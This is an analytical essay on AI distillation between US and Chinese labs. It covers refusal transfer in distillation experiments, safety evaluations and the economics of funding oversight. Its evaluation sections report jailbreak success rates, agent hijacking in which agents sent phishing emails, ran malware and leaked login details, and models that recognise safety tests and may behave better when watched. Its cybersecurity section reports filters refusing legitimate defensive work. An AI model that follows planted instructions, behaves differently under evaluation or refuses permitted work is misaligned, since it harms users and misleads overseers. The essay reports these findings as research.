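In *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) measured how much of a teacher's loss of refusals passes to its student. They weakened the teacher's refusals in five steps by altering its internal activations, and at each step had it answer up to 1,000 harmless prompts. They trained a student, which started as the unaltered model, on those answers. They then gave both models 100 harmful requests, and GPT-4.1 judged the responses. The transfer ratio is the rise in the student's attack success rate, compared with a control student, divided by the rise in the teacher's.

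| Weakening of the teacher | Llama-2: teacher | Llama-2: student | Transfer ratio | Qwen2.5: teacher | Qwen2.5: student | Transfer ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 1% | 2% | Not applicable | 4% | 6% | Not applicable |
| Step 2 | 14% | 1% | −0.08 | 23% | 12% | 0.32 |
| Step 3 | 45% | 5% | 0.07 | 59% | 25% | 0.35 |
| Step 4 | 94% | 25% | 0.25 | 83% | 41% | 0.44 |
| Step 5 | 97% | 33% | 0.32 | 92% | 60% | 0.61 |

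The table leaves out the first step because the teachers had changed too little to give a reliable ratio. The Llama student kept its refusals until its teacher had lost nearly all of its own, then suddenly lost some. The Qwen student lost more of its refusals at each step. König and colleagues attribute the difference to the strength of each model's original safety training, which they did not measure directly. At the last step, 19% of the Llama teacher's answers were garbled, so the previous step gives a better estimate for that model.

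The figures are rough because the test used 100 prompts, but the gap between 6% for the control and 60% for the student is too large to be noise. The researchers limit their finding to distillation within a model family. They also studied a teacher that had lost its refusals, whereas the American complaint concerns a teacher that still has them.

### A rival with its own base model

Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot pretrain their own base models, so these do not share a starting point with Claude or GPT. Subliminal learning therefore gives little reason to expect that Claude's refusals or hidden flaws would reach their models through programming answers. The effect matters more to a company that distils its own model into a version built on the same base, and to developers who fine-tune an open-weight model on the outputs of another model with the same base.

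This may not hold at a larger scale. Feng and colleagues found that more data strengthens transfer within a family, and their data sets were far smaller than the 151 million exchanges that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba. None of these experiments tested a different base model at that scale, so a weak effect could in principle grow with more data. Answers in ordinary prose are also more likely than numbers to pass habits of tone and caution between families, because the student can learn them from the meaning.

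A rival's student is thus likely to learn the teacher's refusals only if the rival collects them as training data. This supports Anthropic's claim that safeguards are unlikely to survive distillation, but only for behaviour learned from the teacher. The student may still refuse some requests, because its developer may add refusals through its own training or start with a model that already has them. If the developer trains for safety first and distils afterwards, the results of Budathoki and colleagues suggest that it would have to repeat some of the safety work. Training on harmless-looking outputs can still make a student more capable in dangerous fields, which may increase the need for safeguards.

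### Does copied conduct hold under pressure?

Even a student trained on the teacher's refusals may not learn the general rule behind them. The teacher's developer compared many answers and used red-teaming to find and correct weaknesses, until the model recognised harmful requests even when they were disguised. The student trains only on refusals to the requests its own developer sent, so it may instead learn a shortcut, such as refusing when certain words appear.

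Guo, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Distillation for LLM Safety*, tested whether distillation could restore refusals that an attacker had trained away. They used the original, safety-trained model as the teacher and included harmful prompts in the training set. The refusals came back, but they were weaker when a request arrived in a different prompt format from the one used in distillation. The original models' refusals also depended on the format, so imitation was not the only cause. Earlier research found that further fine-tuning easily removes refusals, and traced that weakness to safety training that acts mostly on the first few words of an answer.

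Kini and colleagues also told the models explicitly not to produce toxic content. Toxicity fell from 17.7% to 13.5% in the instruction-tuned models, but only from 41.9% to 40.9% in the models fine-tuned on reasoning traces. These models could still write fluent reasoning but had lost much of their response to a direct request for restraint.

Some copied refusals generalise. After the Qwen2.5 student in *SafeSteer* was trained on 100 harmful requests, its attack success rate also fell on two collections of requests written by red-teamers, from 3.8% to 2.0% on one and from 1.0% to nearly zero on the other. However, the student and teacher had the same underlying weights, and the student already had the safety training that the new refusals built on. A rival starting from a base model would have to do that safety training itself.

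## How safe are the models accused of being distilled?

Outsiders can test the many models the accused companies have released without knowing what data they were trained on. Laboratory experiments suggest that a distilled model learns the original model's refusals only if its developer collects them. Tests of released models can reveal weak refusals, but these may have causes other than distillation.

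Many of the most detailed tests come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate Chinese frontier models, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited its results on DeepSeek when he called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". The government that runs CAISI is also one of the accusers.

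### DeepSeek in 2025

In an early test by the networking company Cisco, DeepSeek's model blocked none of the harmful prompts, while OpenAI's GPT-4o blocked 14% and Google's Gemini 36%. DeepSeek's model was therefore less safe than both on this test, but not far behind GPT-4o. *Delving into the Dangers of DeepSeek*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS, says GPT-4o blocked 86% and Gemini 64%, but Cisco published those figures as attack success rates, so CSIS appears to have reversed them.

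CAISI found a much larger gap in September 2025. It compared three DeepSeek models (R1, its May update R1-0528, and V3.1) with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak (a way of wording prompts to get round a model's refusals), compared with 8% for the US models.

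CAISI also tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that an AI agent reads while working for someone else. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely as US frontier models to follow these instructions. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on users' login details. The announcement gives only the ratio, so the actual rates could be 12% and 1%, or 96% and 8%.

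The lack of deployment safeguards around open-weight models probably does not explain the whole gap in the jailbreak results. One of the US models, gpt-oss, is open-weight like DeepSeek's, so OpenAI cannot put classifiers around a copy that someone else runs. If the 8% is an average over all four US models, gpt-oss responded to at most 32% of the requests, which would require the other three to have responded to none. Even then, R1-0528 would have responded about three times as often.

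### Mixed results in 2026

In April 2026 CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro but reported only its capabilities, which it judged to be about eight months behind the frontier. Its next detailed safety results were for GLM-5.2, an open-weight model Z.AI released in June. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) compares it with DeepSeek V4, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 and several US models.

GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious requests for help with cyberattacks, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But it never refused on ten tasks that stated no malicious purpose and asked it to build working exploits for flaws in the software that runs code in Google's Chrome browser. It answered sensitive biological questions less often than the other Chinese models, but much more often than the US models.

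None of 31 public hijacking attacks succeeded against GLM-5.2. CAISI then used an automated system to develop new attacks, and GLM-5.2 appeared to withstand more of them than the other open-weight models did, but fewer than the US closed models did. DeepSeek's 2025 results therefore can't represent all the accused companies.

The comparison with US models has a flaw, which CAISI discloses. It ran the US models with the classifiers and other deployment safeguards that ordinary customers encounter, and ran the Chinese models from their weights with no added safeguards. Let $f$ be the share of requests that deployment safeguards stop, and $r$ the share of the remaining requests that the model itself refuses. The share that gets an answer is

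$$c = (1-f)(1-r)$$

For a model run without safeguards, $f = 0$, so $c$ depends only on how often the model refuses. For a US model behind classifiers, a low $c$ could come from the classifiers or from the model's own refusals, so the test doesn't isolate trained-in behaviour. It is still a fair guide to what a user can get from each product. CAISI did not test Z.AI's and DeepSeek's own services, and notes that they might give different results.

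The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) joined CAISI to test Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or offensive operations. The assessment gives no refusal rate for Kimi K3, and there is no US rate for comparison because the testers switched off the US models' deployment safeguards to measure their full ability.

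K3 was also less capable than the best US models. In a simulated attack on a corporate network, it reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the strongest US models, though it completed the attack in one of ten attempts. Weak refusals are less dangerous in a weaker model, but K3 could evidently do some harm if someone directed it to.

### Filters or refusals?

*CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026), a larger academic test, shows how much of the difference can come from deployment safeguards. The researchers built 430 tasks from software with security flaws. For each task, they asked a model to find and explain a flaw, write a proof of concept that triggers it, and write a working exploit. Three security experts rated how close each proof of concept would bring an attacker to a usable weapon. The researchers counted requests for explanations and for the less dangerous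 proofs of concept as safe (587 requests) and the rest as risky (703).

Of seven closed US models, five refused every risky request. The other two, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Terra, completed 21.6% and 41.4% of the risky requests whose results the researchers could check. The three Chinese open-weight models completed between 59.3% and 63.6%. Out of all 1,290 requests, Z.AI's GLM 5.3 refused none, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash refused five and Xiaomi's MiMo V2.6 Pro refused ten.

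The US companies' filters, or automatic switches to another model, accounted for 5,586 of the 5,614 refusals from the US models. The models themselves explicitly refused 28 of 9,030 requests, a rate of 0.3%, compared with 0.4% for DeepSeek's model. The US models might have refused more requests if the filters had been off, because a model can't refuse a request that a filter has already stopped. The test therefore can't measure $r$ when $f$ is close to 1. Still, nearly all the protection it measured came from the filters and switches, which distillation cannot copy.

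The filters also blocked legitimate work. The five strictest US models refused 28% to 62% of the safe requests, including every low-risk proof of concept. Saebo and colleagues write that after OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts open models, in July 2026, the company turned to open-weight models for its defensive work because frontier agents refused to help.

### Where Chinese models refuse more

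*ELBench* (Jiang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested models for use in schools and got the opposite result. It includes 250 requests that a school assistant should decline. DeepSeek V4 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Z.AI's GLM-5.1 declined 94.7% to 99.0% of them, while Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash declined 39.5% to 50.4%.

The researchers work at institutions in mainland China, and their requests include both content that is sensitive under Chinese norms and content that is harmful anywhere. The gap between the Chinese and US models was 28.9 percentage points larger on the region-specific requests. The researchers acknowledge that refusing those requests shows only that a model follows one jurisdiction's rules. But the Chinese models also refused more of the universally harmful requests, so local norms don't fully explain the result.

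Two further tests show how much the accused companies differ. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a paper introducing an open-source model of that name, reports how often models fully refused 194 malicious agentic requests. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026) measures the share of unsafe answers to Chinese-language safety questions. Neither result includes a US model.

| Developer | Malicious agent requests refused | Unsafe answers in Chinese |
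|---|---|---|
| Z.AI | 71.6% (GLM-5.2) | Not tested |
| Moonshot | 69.6% (Kimi K3) | 28.4% (Kimi-K2.5) |
| DeepSeek | 58.8% (V4 Flash) | Between 12.9% and 28.4% (V3.2) |
| MiniMax | Not tested | 12.9% (M2.5) |
| Alibaba | Not tested | 11.1% (Qwen3.5) |

The K2-Horizon model itself refused 58.2% of the agent requests, about the same share as DeepSeek's model. None of these evaluations covers StepFun, the sixth company the US agencies named.

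### Models that notice the test

A model that recognises a safety test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. *SayDo* (2026), a safety test that extends to models controlling robots, looked for signs of this in the models' reasoning on hazardous tasks. It found them in 39% of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's runs, 13% of Kimi K3's, 1% of GPT-6 Astra's and none of Claude Fable 5.2's. By this measure, the Chinese models' safety results are less trustworthy.

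The difference may be partly due to how much of the models' reasoning the researchers could read. DeepSeek and Moonshot publish their models' weights, so a tester can see the full reasoning trace, while US sellers often show only a summary. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports a research lab's finding that Chinese models went within a few months from almost no awareness of being tested to nearly the level of US models. That is hard to reconcile with US rates of zero or 1%, unless the US models were aware of being tested and the *SayDo* researchers couldn't see it.

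In a joint report on Chinese models published in November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned that the models' behaviour can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect. The warning has some basis because models can be aware that they are being tested, but US models have the same problem.

### Why refusals might be weak

Weak refusals in an accused company's model could result from missing deployment safeguards, low spending on safety training, a product decision, or the loss of refusals during distillation. Several of these causes may apply to one model.

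The explanation with the strongest evidence is missing deployment safeguards. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* notes that a developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer apply monitoring, classifiers and user bans to every copy. A company that hosts the model can still add a filter, and all ten of MiMo's refusals in the test by Saebo and colleagues came from its host's filter. A developer that trained entirely on its own data would have the same gap after releasing its weights, so this explanation has nothing to do with distillation.

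Outsiders can't see how much the companies spend on safety training, so they look at what the companies publish. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models released between 2021 and mid-September 2026 by nine Chinese developers, including all six that the US agencies accused. According to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*, only 31 releases had a published safety result for the specific model, and nine of those had one by launch. SemiAnalysis also found no major Chinese developer that had released a frontier text model with published tests for all three of cyber, biological and loss-of-control dangers.

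The 3.6% figure makes disclosure look rarer than it is for the most important models. According to Arab48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026), an Arabic report on the same study, SemiAnalysis counted other sizes and versions of a model separately and did not credit them with the main model's result. It also cautioned that a company with no published result may still have run tests. The study gives no equivalent figure for US developers. They also publish many variants, though the leading ones publish safety reports for some major models.

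DeepSeek says it runs safety evaluations and red-teaming, and uses specialised training data to bring its models closer to human values. Chinese developers also disclose some failures. Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, reports in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* that their technical papers describe agents exploiting network access and crashing internal systems, though none discloses an agent breaking out of a properly secured test environment. This suggests that these companies do some safety work, but it doesn't show how much they spend on it.

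The companies also decide what their models will do. Ding and Anderson, in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, report that Alibaba and Moonshot reduced the offensive cyber abilities of recent models after the Chinese government proposed banning exports of AI tools that could attack critical infrastructure. Alibaba also kept back the weights of its latest flagship. Z.AI carried out security reviews and warned organisations about vulnerabilities before it released GLM-5.3's weights in August.

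GLM-5.3 then refused none of the 1,290 requests in the test by Saebo and colleagues. Z.AI therefore did safety work on the model but still released it in a form that would write exploits. The company may have wanted the model to be useful to security professionals, or thought refusals pointless in a model whose users can train them away. Either would be a product choice, and we can't tell which from the model's answers alone.

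The remaining explanation is that the developer started with a model that refused harmful requests, then weakened that behaviour by training it on a teacher's programming and reasoning data. This has happened in small laboratory models, so it could have happened here. If it were the main cause, companies that copied more might have less safe models. By Anthropic's February count, MiniMax had nearly four times as many exchanges with Claude as Moonshot, yet MiniMax-M2.5 gave unsafe answers in Chinese less than half as often as Kimi-K2.5. This is a weak check because nobody outside the companies knows how many of these exchanges were used to train either model, and the two companies may have done different amounts of safety training afterwards.

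### Political censorship

The accused companies' models are restricted on some subjects where the American models they were allegedly distilled from are not. In CAISI's 2025 test, DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the US models did. In CAISI's evaluation later that year, Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese, roughly the same as DeepSeek R1-0528. Kimi's figure was 7% in English and lower in Spanish and Arabic.

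This is alignment in the sense that the models behave as an authority wants, and it is unlikely to have come from a US model's ordinary answers. The difference between languages suggests that Chinese-language training produced much of it. Developers may have trained the models to follow the party line, or the models may have learned it from censored Chinese websites. Anthropic alleges that DeepSeek had Claude write evasive answers to political questions, which, if true, would be evidence of deliberate training.

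The models' political behavior also shows that a single overall safety score can mislead, because a developer can train a model to be strict about some subjects and permissive about others. DeepSeek and Z.AI models refused nearly everything in the schools test and almost nothing in the cybersecurity test, although the two tests used different versions. Their developers can evidently train models to refuse, so the permissiveness in cybersecurity reflects priorities and missing filters more than a lack of technique.

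### The comparison that would isolate distillation

To measure how distillation affects safety, a researcher would need two models with the same base model and later training, except that one also trained on the teacher's answers. The researcher would run both from their weights, without filters, and give them the same harmful and harmless requests. A difference in refusals could then be attributed to the teacher's answers. None of the evaluations described above includes such a pair.

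CNAS considers such an experiment infeasible for measuring capability, partly because of its cost. Measuring safety this way could be cheaper, since researchers could start both models from the same finished base model and repeat only the later training. Outsiders can do this with a published base model, but they don't have the company's training recipe or the answers it collected.

Comparing the refusals of DeepSeek's R1-Zero and R1 would not reveal the effect of training on worked examples. Both models started from V3 and only R1 trained on the examples, but R1 also went through other training that R1-Zero did not.

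The accused companies could run a controlled experiment on how distillation affected their models' refusals, because they know which data they used. They have little reason to publish it, since either result would confirm that they had collected a rival's answers. Outsiders could run a similar experiment by distilling an open-weight model such as gpt-oss into a larger student than the ones Budathoki and colleagues used, which had two to three billion parameters and learned from other open models. However, a different teacher and different prompts might not have the same effect as months of Claude's programming answers.

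## Who ends up paying for oversight?

A developer that trains on a leading model's answers and adds no safeguards saves on both development and safety, and competes with a company that paid for both. Advocates of a tough response tend to count the two savings together. *AI Distillation Attacks*, a paper from the think tank IAPS, defines a distillation attack partly by the copier's failure to invest in research, compute or safety infrastructure. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* argues that Chinese laboratories avoid the compute, engineering and safety costs of the models they copy, and so weaken the business that pays for those models. But a rule that made copiers pay for oversight would remove only the safety saving, so the size of each saving matters.

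### Two kinds of free-riding

To free-ride is to benefit from something that someone else paid for. A follower free-rides on a leader's capability when it acquires some of the leader's abilities for less than they cost to develop, and on the leader's oversight when its model picks up good conduct that the leader paid to train in. A follower that does no oversight and picks up no good conduct has lower costs, but it isn't free-riding on the leader's oversight.

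In an illustrative example, a leader spends 100 on capability and 20 on oversight. A follower spends 30 on distillation, including the base model and experiments it still has to supply, and nothing on oversight. The leader spends 90 more than the follower, and oversight accounts for 20 of that gap, or 22%.

In general, let $K$ be the leader's spending on capability, $d$ the follower's spending on distillation, and $V$ and $v$ what the leader and the follower spend on oversight. The gap is

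$$G = (K - d) + (V - v)$$

and oversight's share of it is $(V - v)/G$. The table varies the oversight figures and keeps $K$ at 100 and $d$ at 30.

| Case | Leader spends | Follower spends | Gap | Due to oversight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader spends 20 on oversight, follower nothing | 120 | 30 | 90 | 20 (22%) |
| Leader spends 100 on oversight, follower nothing | 200 | 30 | 170 | 100 (59%) |
| Neither does any oversight | 100 | 30 | 70 | 0 |
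| Follower has to match the leader's 20 | 120 | 50 | 70 | 0 |
| Follower has to match it, but gets a quarter free | 120 | 45 | 75 | 5 (7%) |

If oversight costs the leader 70, the same amount the follower saves on capability, it accounts for half the gap between their costs. If it costs less, a rule that made both companies pay for oversight would leave most of the follower's advantage in place.

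Suppose the follower's model learns from the leader's answers, at no extra cost, a quarter of the good conduct that the oversight was meant to secure. If nobody requires the follower to do any oversight, it still spends 30 and the gap is still 90. The benefit goes to the people who use its model or could be harmed by it. The follower saves money only if it has to reach the leader's standard, because it then pays 15 for oversight instead of 20.

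It is hard to say how realistic 100 and 30 are. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared what three companies spent on computing for research and development. OpenAI spent about $5 billion in 2024, 9.6% of it on the final training runs of models it released. MiniMax spent $141 million over a year, 22.6% of it on final runs, and Z.ai spent $216 million, 12.3% of it on final runs. Most of the rest went to experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models.

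A follower that learns from the leader what works should need fewer experiments, so final training runs should take a larger share of its spending. MiniMax fits this prediction and Z.ai doesn't. But MiniMax's share falls to about 12% without its Hailuo video models, although that calculation understates the share. Denain and Wu consider the evidence inconclusive. They also point out that followers learn from publications, rumours and knowing that something is possible, so a follower would still save some money on developing capabilities if distillation stopped.

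### How a price cut could reach the oversight budget

A cheaper rival can also force the leader to lower its price. Suppose the leader in the example earned 150 before the follower arrived and keeps the same customers afterwards.

| Cut in the leader's price | Revenue | Profit with oversight | Profit without oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 150 | 30 | 50 |
| 10% | 135 | 15 | 35 |
| 20% | 120 | 0 | 20 |
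| 30% | 105 | −15 | 5 |

The leader breaks even at a price cut of 20% with oversight and 33% without it. The follower could force a 33% cut even if it saved nothing on oversight, because its saving of 70 on capability is enough to undercut the leader.

The leader would not necessarily reduce its oversight. Dropping oversight saves 20 at every price in the table, so a company that cared only about profit and gained nothing from oversight would have dropped it before the follower arrived. Copying can weaken oversight if the leader had been paying for it out of profits it could otherwise have kept, or if investors refuse to fund its losses. Copying can also change how much customers will pay for a safer product.

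Anthropic is at least set up to give up some profit. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its stock market listing, Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. It must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and its stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI. This duty does not require a set amount of spending on oversight, so the company could still cut that spending when money is short.

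Economic theory gives conflicting answers about how competition affects safety spending. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) analyses one provider that sells access to a language model to competing firms, which build products on it. Both the provider and the firms may invest in safety because it helps them make money. Competition generally leads the firms to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit, but this can still be less than the public would want.

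UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes a study of the race to develop artificial general intelligence, which could do a wide range of cognitive work at or above human level. Ethan Bueno de Mesquita and Wioletta Dziuda of the University of Chicago and Mattias Polborn of Vanderbilt University assume that being first is worth an enormous amount. In their study, money that a company spends on moving faster can't go to safety, and each company spends a larger share on speed when more companies are in the race.

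The two analyses differ mainly in whether safety helps a company compete. In one, safety attracts business, which is probably the case when selling to banks and hospitals. In the other, it slows the company down, which is closer to what happens in the race to release the most capable model.

Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors also found that giving companies more resources can improve safety when only a few are competing, because they can invest in both safety and capability. This supports the claim that profits pay for oversight. But a distilling company adds to the pressure in such a race only if it has some chance of finishing first, and a company that depends on a leader's outputs may not have one.

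### What developers spend on oversight

No leading developer appears to publish a total for its oversight spending, so nobody outside the companies can put real numbers into the example. The total is hard to work out partly because the same staff, chips and training runs often make a model both more useful and safer.

Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to its prospectus, as reported in The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*. This includes running Claude for customers as well as developing it. If only 5% of that went to oversight, it would come to about $450 million in six months, over three times what MiniMax spent on all its research computing in a year. A follower of MiniMax's size couldn't match that spending, but it might still meet a standard based on passing certain tests, since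 a test doesn't become more expensive when the developer spends more on training.

In July 2023, OpenAI pledged that over the next four years it would give 20% of the computing power it had already secured to a new team that would work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike led the team. Both left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike said publicly that the team had struggled to get computing power, and Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the team, that it had never received anything close to the promised share.

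The pledge covered only the computing power that OpenAI had in 2023, so it would have become a much smaller share of the total as the company grew. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*, OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. OpenAI has not committed to spending a fifth of that, or $10 billion, on safety.

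Others have tried to estimate companies' safety effort from their publications. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) reports a common belief among people who work on AI safety that Anthropic devotes the largest share of its resources to safety, followed by Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Thinking Machines, with Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba at the bottom. The essay compares this ranking with how much safety research each company publishes. A cross-post of the essay acknowledges that the link between publications and actual effort is dubious. A company can publish little and still spend heavily on classifiers and account checks.

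Some of the cost never appears in a budget because it consists of sales that a company gave up or delayed. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the AI newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz recounts how Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, recently listed such choices in reply to a critic. They include very strict filters on biology, the delay of its Mythos model and the refusal to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz agrees that these cost Anthropic a substantial amount, though he thinks other considerations forced several of them. The Indian Express adds that Anthropic delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns. None of these accounts estimates how much the decisions cost.

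### Whether copying has drained the leaders' revenue

If copying is reducing the money that pays for oversight, the leading developers' finances should eventually worsen. Anthropic's revenue rose from $1.16 billion in the first half of 2025 to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, and its computing costs fell from 201% of revenue to 55%. The company still made an operating loss of $693 million, down from $2.14 billion. *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports a net loss of $80.7 billion, which came mostly from a $72.4 billion accounting charge that reflected the company's rising valuation and used no cash.

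Anthropic's revenue reached $16.8 billion in the third quarter, but growth fell to 45% from 145% in the previous quarter. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, cites Bloomberg for an adjusted operating margin of 11%, or about $1.8 billion. An 11% price cut would have eliminated that profit if customers had bought no more than before. Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown to users' dislike of several Claude Opus models, data retention issues with Claude Fable, and the strength of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI also has to pay for oversight, so copying is not needed to explain the slowdown.

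Morningstar estimates that the price of processing a given amount of text at a given level of performance fell 97% between the end of 2024 and autumn 2026, from $17 to 50 cents, according to *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*, an AFP story in Hürriyet Daily News. OpenAI cut the price of one of its main models by 80% in July, and Anthropic cut the price of Claude Opus by 20% in September. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro costs half as much as Claude Opus 5.5.

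Copying may have contributed to these cuts, but so may better chips, more efficient models and competition between American companies. The 97% fall applies to a fixed level of performance, so it mainly hurts a company that keeps selling models no better than last year's.

Anthropic would have needed 25% more usage to keep its Opus revenue level after its September price cut, and OpenAI would have needed five times as much usage to offset its July cut. Malik Ahmed Khan, an analyst at Morningstar, thinks that even a 90% price cut wouldn't reduce total spending on AI while usage keeps growing at its current pace. His forecast covers the whole industry, so an individual company could still lose revenue.

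Anthropic also has plenty of cash. Mowshowitz calculates that it has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion. But it has committed to pay at least $417 billion for chips and servers, regardless of how its business does. That is nearly 13 years of sales at its first-half pace. A serious fall in its prices could therefore leave less money for everything else, including oversight. The accounts so far show no sign that copying has caused such a fall, though they don't rule out that Anthropic would have earned more without the copying.

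### A follower that stays behind

The leader may keep most of its margin if the copy is clearly worse. Sen, Wu and Ziani (2026), in *What Can Firms Do in the Face of Model Distillation?*, give a simple way to see when this holds. Each user has a sensitivity to quality, $s$, and gets a benefit of $sq - p$ from a model of quality $q$ at price $p$. The user chooses the model with the larger benefit, or neither if both are negative. Write $q_1$ and $p_1$ for the leader and $q_2$ and $p_2$ for the copy. A user is indifferent between them when $sq_1 - p_1 = sq_2 - p_2$, which gives

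$$s^* = \frac{p_1 - p_2}{q_1 - q_2}$$

Users who are more sensitive to quality than $s^*$ buy from the leader.

In this illustration, users' sensitivities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the leader sells quality 10 at a price of 5. Without the copy, the leader serves the half of users with a sensitivity above 0.5. The copy's price is a third of its quality, compared with half for the leader.

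| Quality of the copy | Price of the copy | Buy from the leader | Buy the copy | Buy neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No copy | | 50% | | 50% |
| 2 | 0.67 | 46% | 21% | 33% |
| 4 | 1.33 | 39% | 28% | 33% |
| 6 | 2.00 | 25% | 42% | 33% |
| 8 | 2.67 | 0% | 67% | 33% |

In this example, a copy of quality 4 takes about a fifth of the leader's sales, and a copy of quality 8 takes all of them. The example keeps the leader's price fixed, as Sen and colleagues do in this part of their analysis, but a real company would cut its price or release a better model. The copy also attracts users who previously bought nothing. Sen and colleagues find that distillation can leave users better off because the market offers them better models.

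The same analysis also bears on whether a leader can pass the cost of oversight on to its customers. The copier buys the leader's answers at the leader's price and pays for them out of what it earns from users. With evenly spread sensitivities, raising a low price makes the copier distil more, because it has more to gain from a good model. Above a threshold, raising the price makes it distil less, because it can win customers by being cheap. A price rise to fund oversight could therefore increase or reduce copying, depending on the starting price.

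Data from Vercel, a platform that routes developers' requests to different AI models, fit this division of the market. Open models processed over half its text in August 2026, up from 13% in April, but Anthropic still received nearly two-thirds of the spending. If both figures cover the same month, customers paid at least close to twice as much per unit of text for Anthropic's models as for open ones. Many were evidently willing to pay for something that cheaper models didn't offer. But Vercel is only one platform, and many open models were developed without copying anyone else's.

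Distillation can bring a competitor's benchmark scores close to the leading model's even when the competitor's model is further behind overall. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) points out that imitation works badly on long tasks, and that a competitor can't buy the data a company collects by serving its own customers. But investors see the benchmarks, so the leading company could find it harder to raise money before it has lost many customers.

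Falling behind would be expensive for a leading AI company even without oversight. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) treats a model as an asset whose value depends on its advantage over rivals. When one company invests, its rivals' existing models lose value, and even the market leader's model loses value quickly if the leader fails to keep up. Copying would speed up this loss whatever the leader spent on safety. But Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, thinks policymakers should first ask how much distillation contributes to the threat, which is a reason for caution about the size of this effect.

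### Would companies spend a longer lead on oversight?

Anthropic says distillation lets competitors gain abilities in a fraction of the time and at a fraction of the cost. *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, a student article by Hansen (2026), argues that a wider gap with China would give American companies time to slow down and test their models more thoroughly.

A month of testing would use up a quarter of the average four-month lead that closed models have over open ones. The delay would also be expensive, because over 80% of Anthropic's revenue last quarter came from models less than six months old. The company says in its prospectus that its precautions may make its models improve more slowly than those of less careful rivals. Companies list many possible risks in a prospectus, so this is weak evidence that the slowdown has happened.

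The trouble with Hansen's argument is that Anthropic's nearest rivals are American. According to Hürriyet Daily News, none of the paid models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google has stayed ahead for long. A longer lead over Moonshot would not give Anthropic more time against OpenAI. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as ruling out a slower pace unless the whole industry joins in, although Anthropic will admit outside evaluators even if other companies do not. Nathan Calvin, the critic to whom Amodei replied, pointed out that Anthropic had abandoned its earlier commitments to slow down or stop by itself if it could not give enough assurance about the risks. He also cited the company's remark that "you can't do safety from second place".

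That remark supports the claim that a lead allows for oversight, since it implies that a company can't do much for safety if it falls behind. It could also justify putting speed first indefinitely. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors found that if one company could convincingly commit to a slower, safer approach, its competitors should slow down too. Anthropic's decisions suggest that it doesn't expect its rivals to respond this way.

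### Does copying spread good conduct?

Copying could also make some models safer. A developer that would never have paid for safety training might get some of the leading model's safe behavior along with the answers it wanted. This matters more as open models take a larger share of use, as they did on Vercel. Even a small part of Claude's caution might prevent more harm in a model that handled a large share of the world's requests than in one few people used.

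The argument depends on what the developer would have done without distillation. If it would have trained on its own data and done no safety work, a copy that inherits some caution is an improvement. If it would have produced a weaker model, the copy may be more dangerous despite that caution. Given the experiments on refusals, the campaigns Anthropic describes probably passed on little good conduct, because they mainly collected technical answers.

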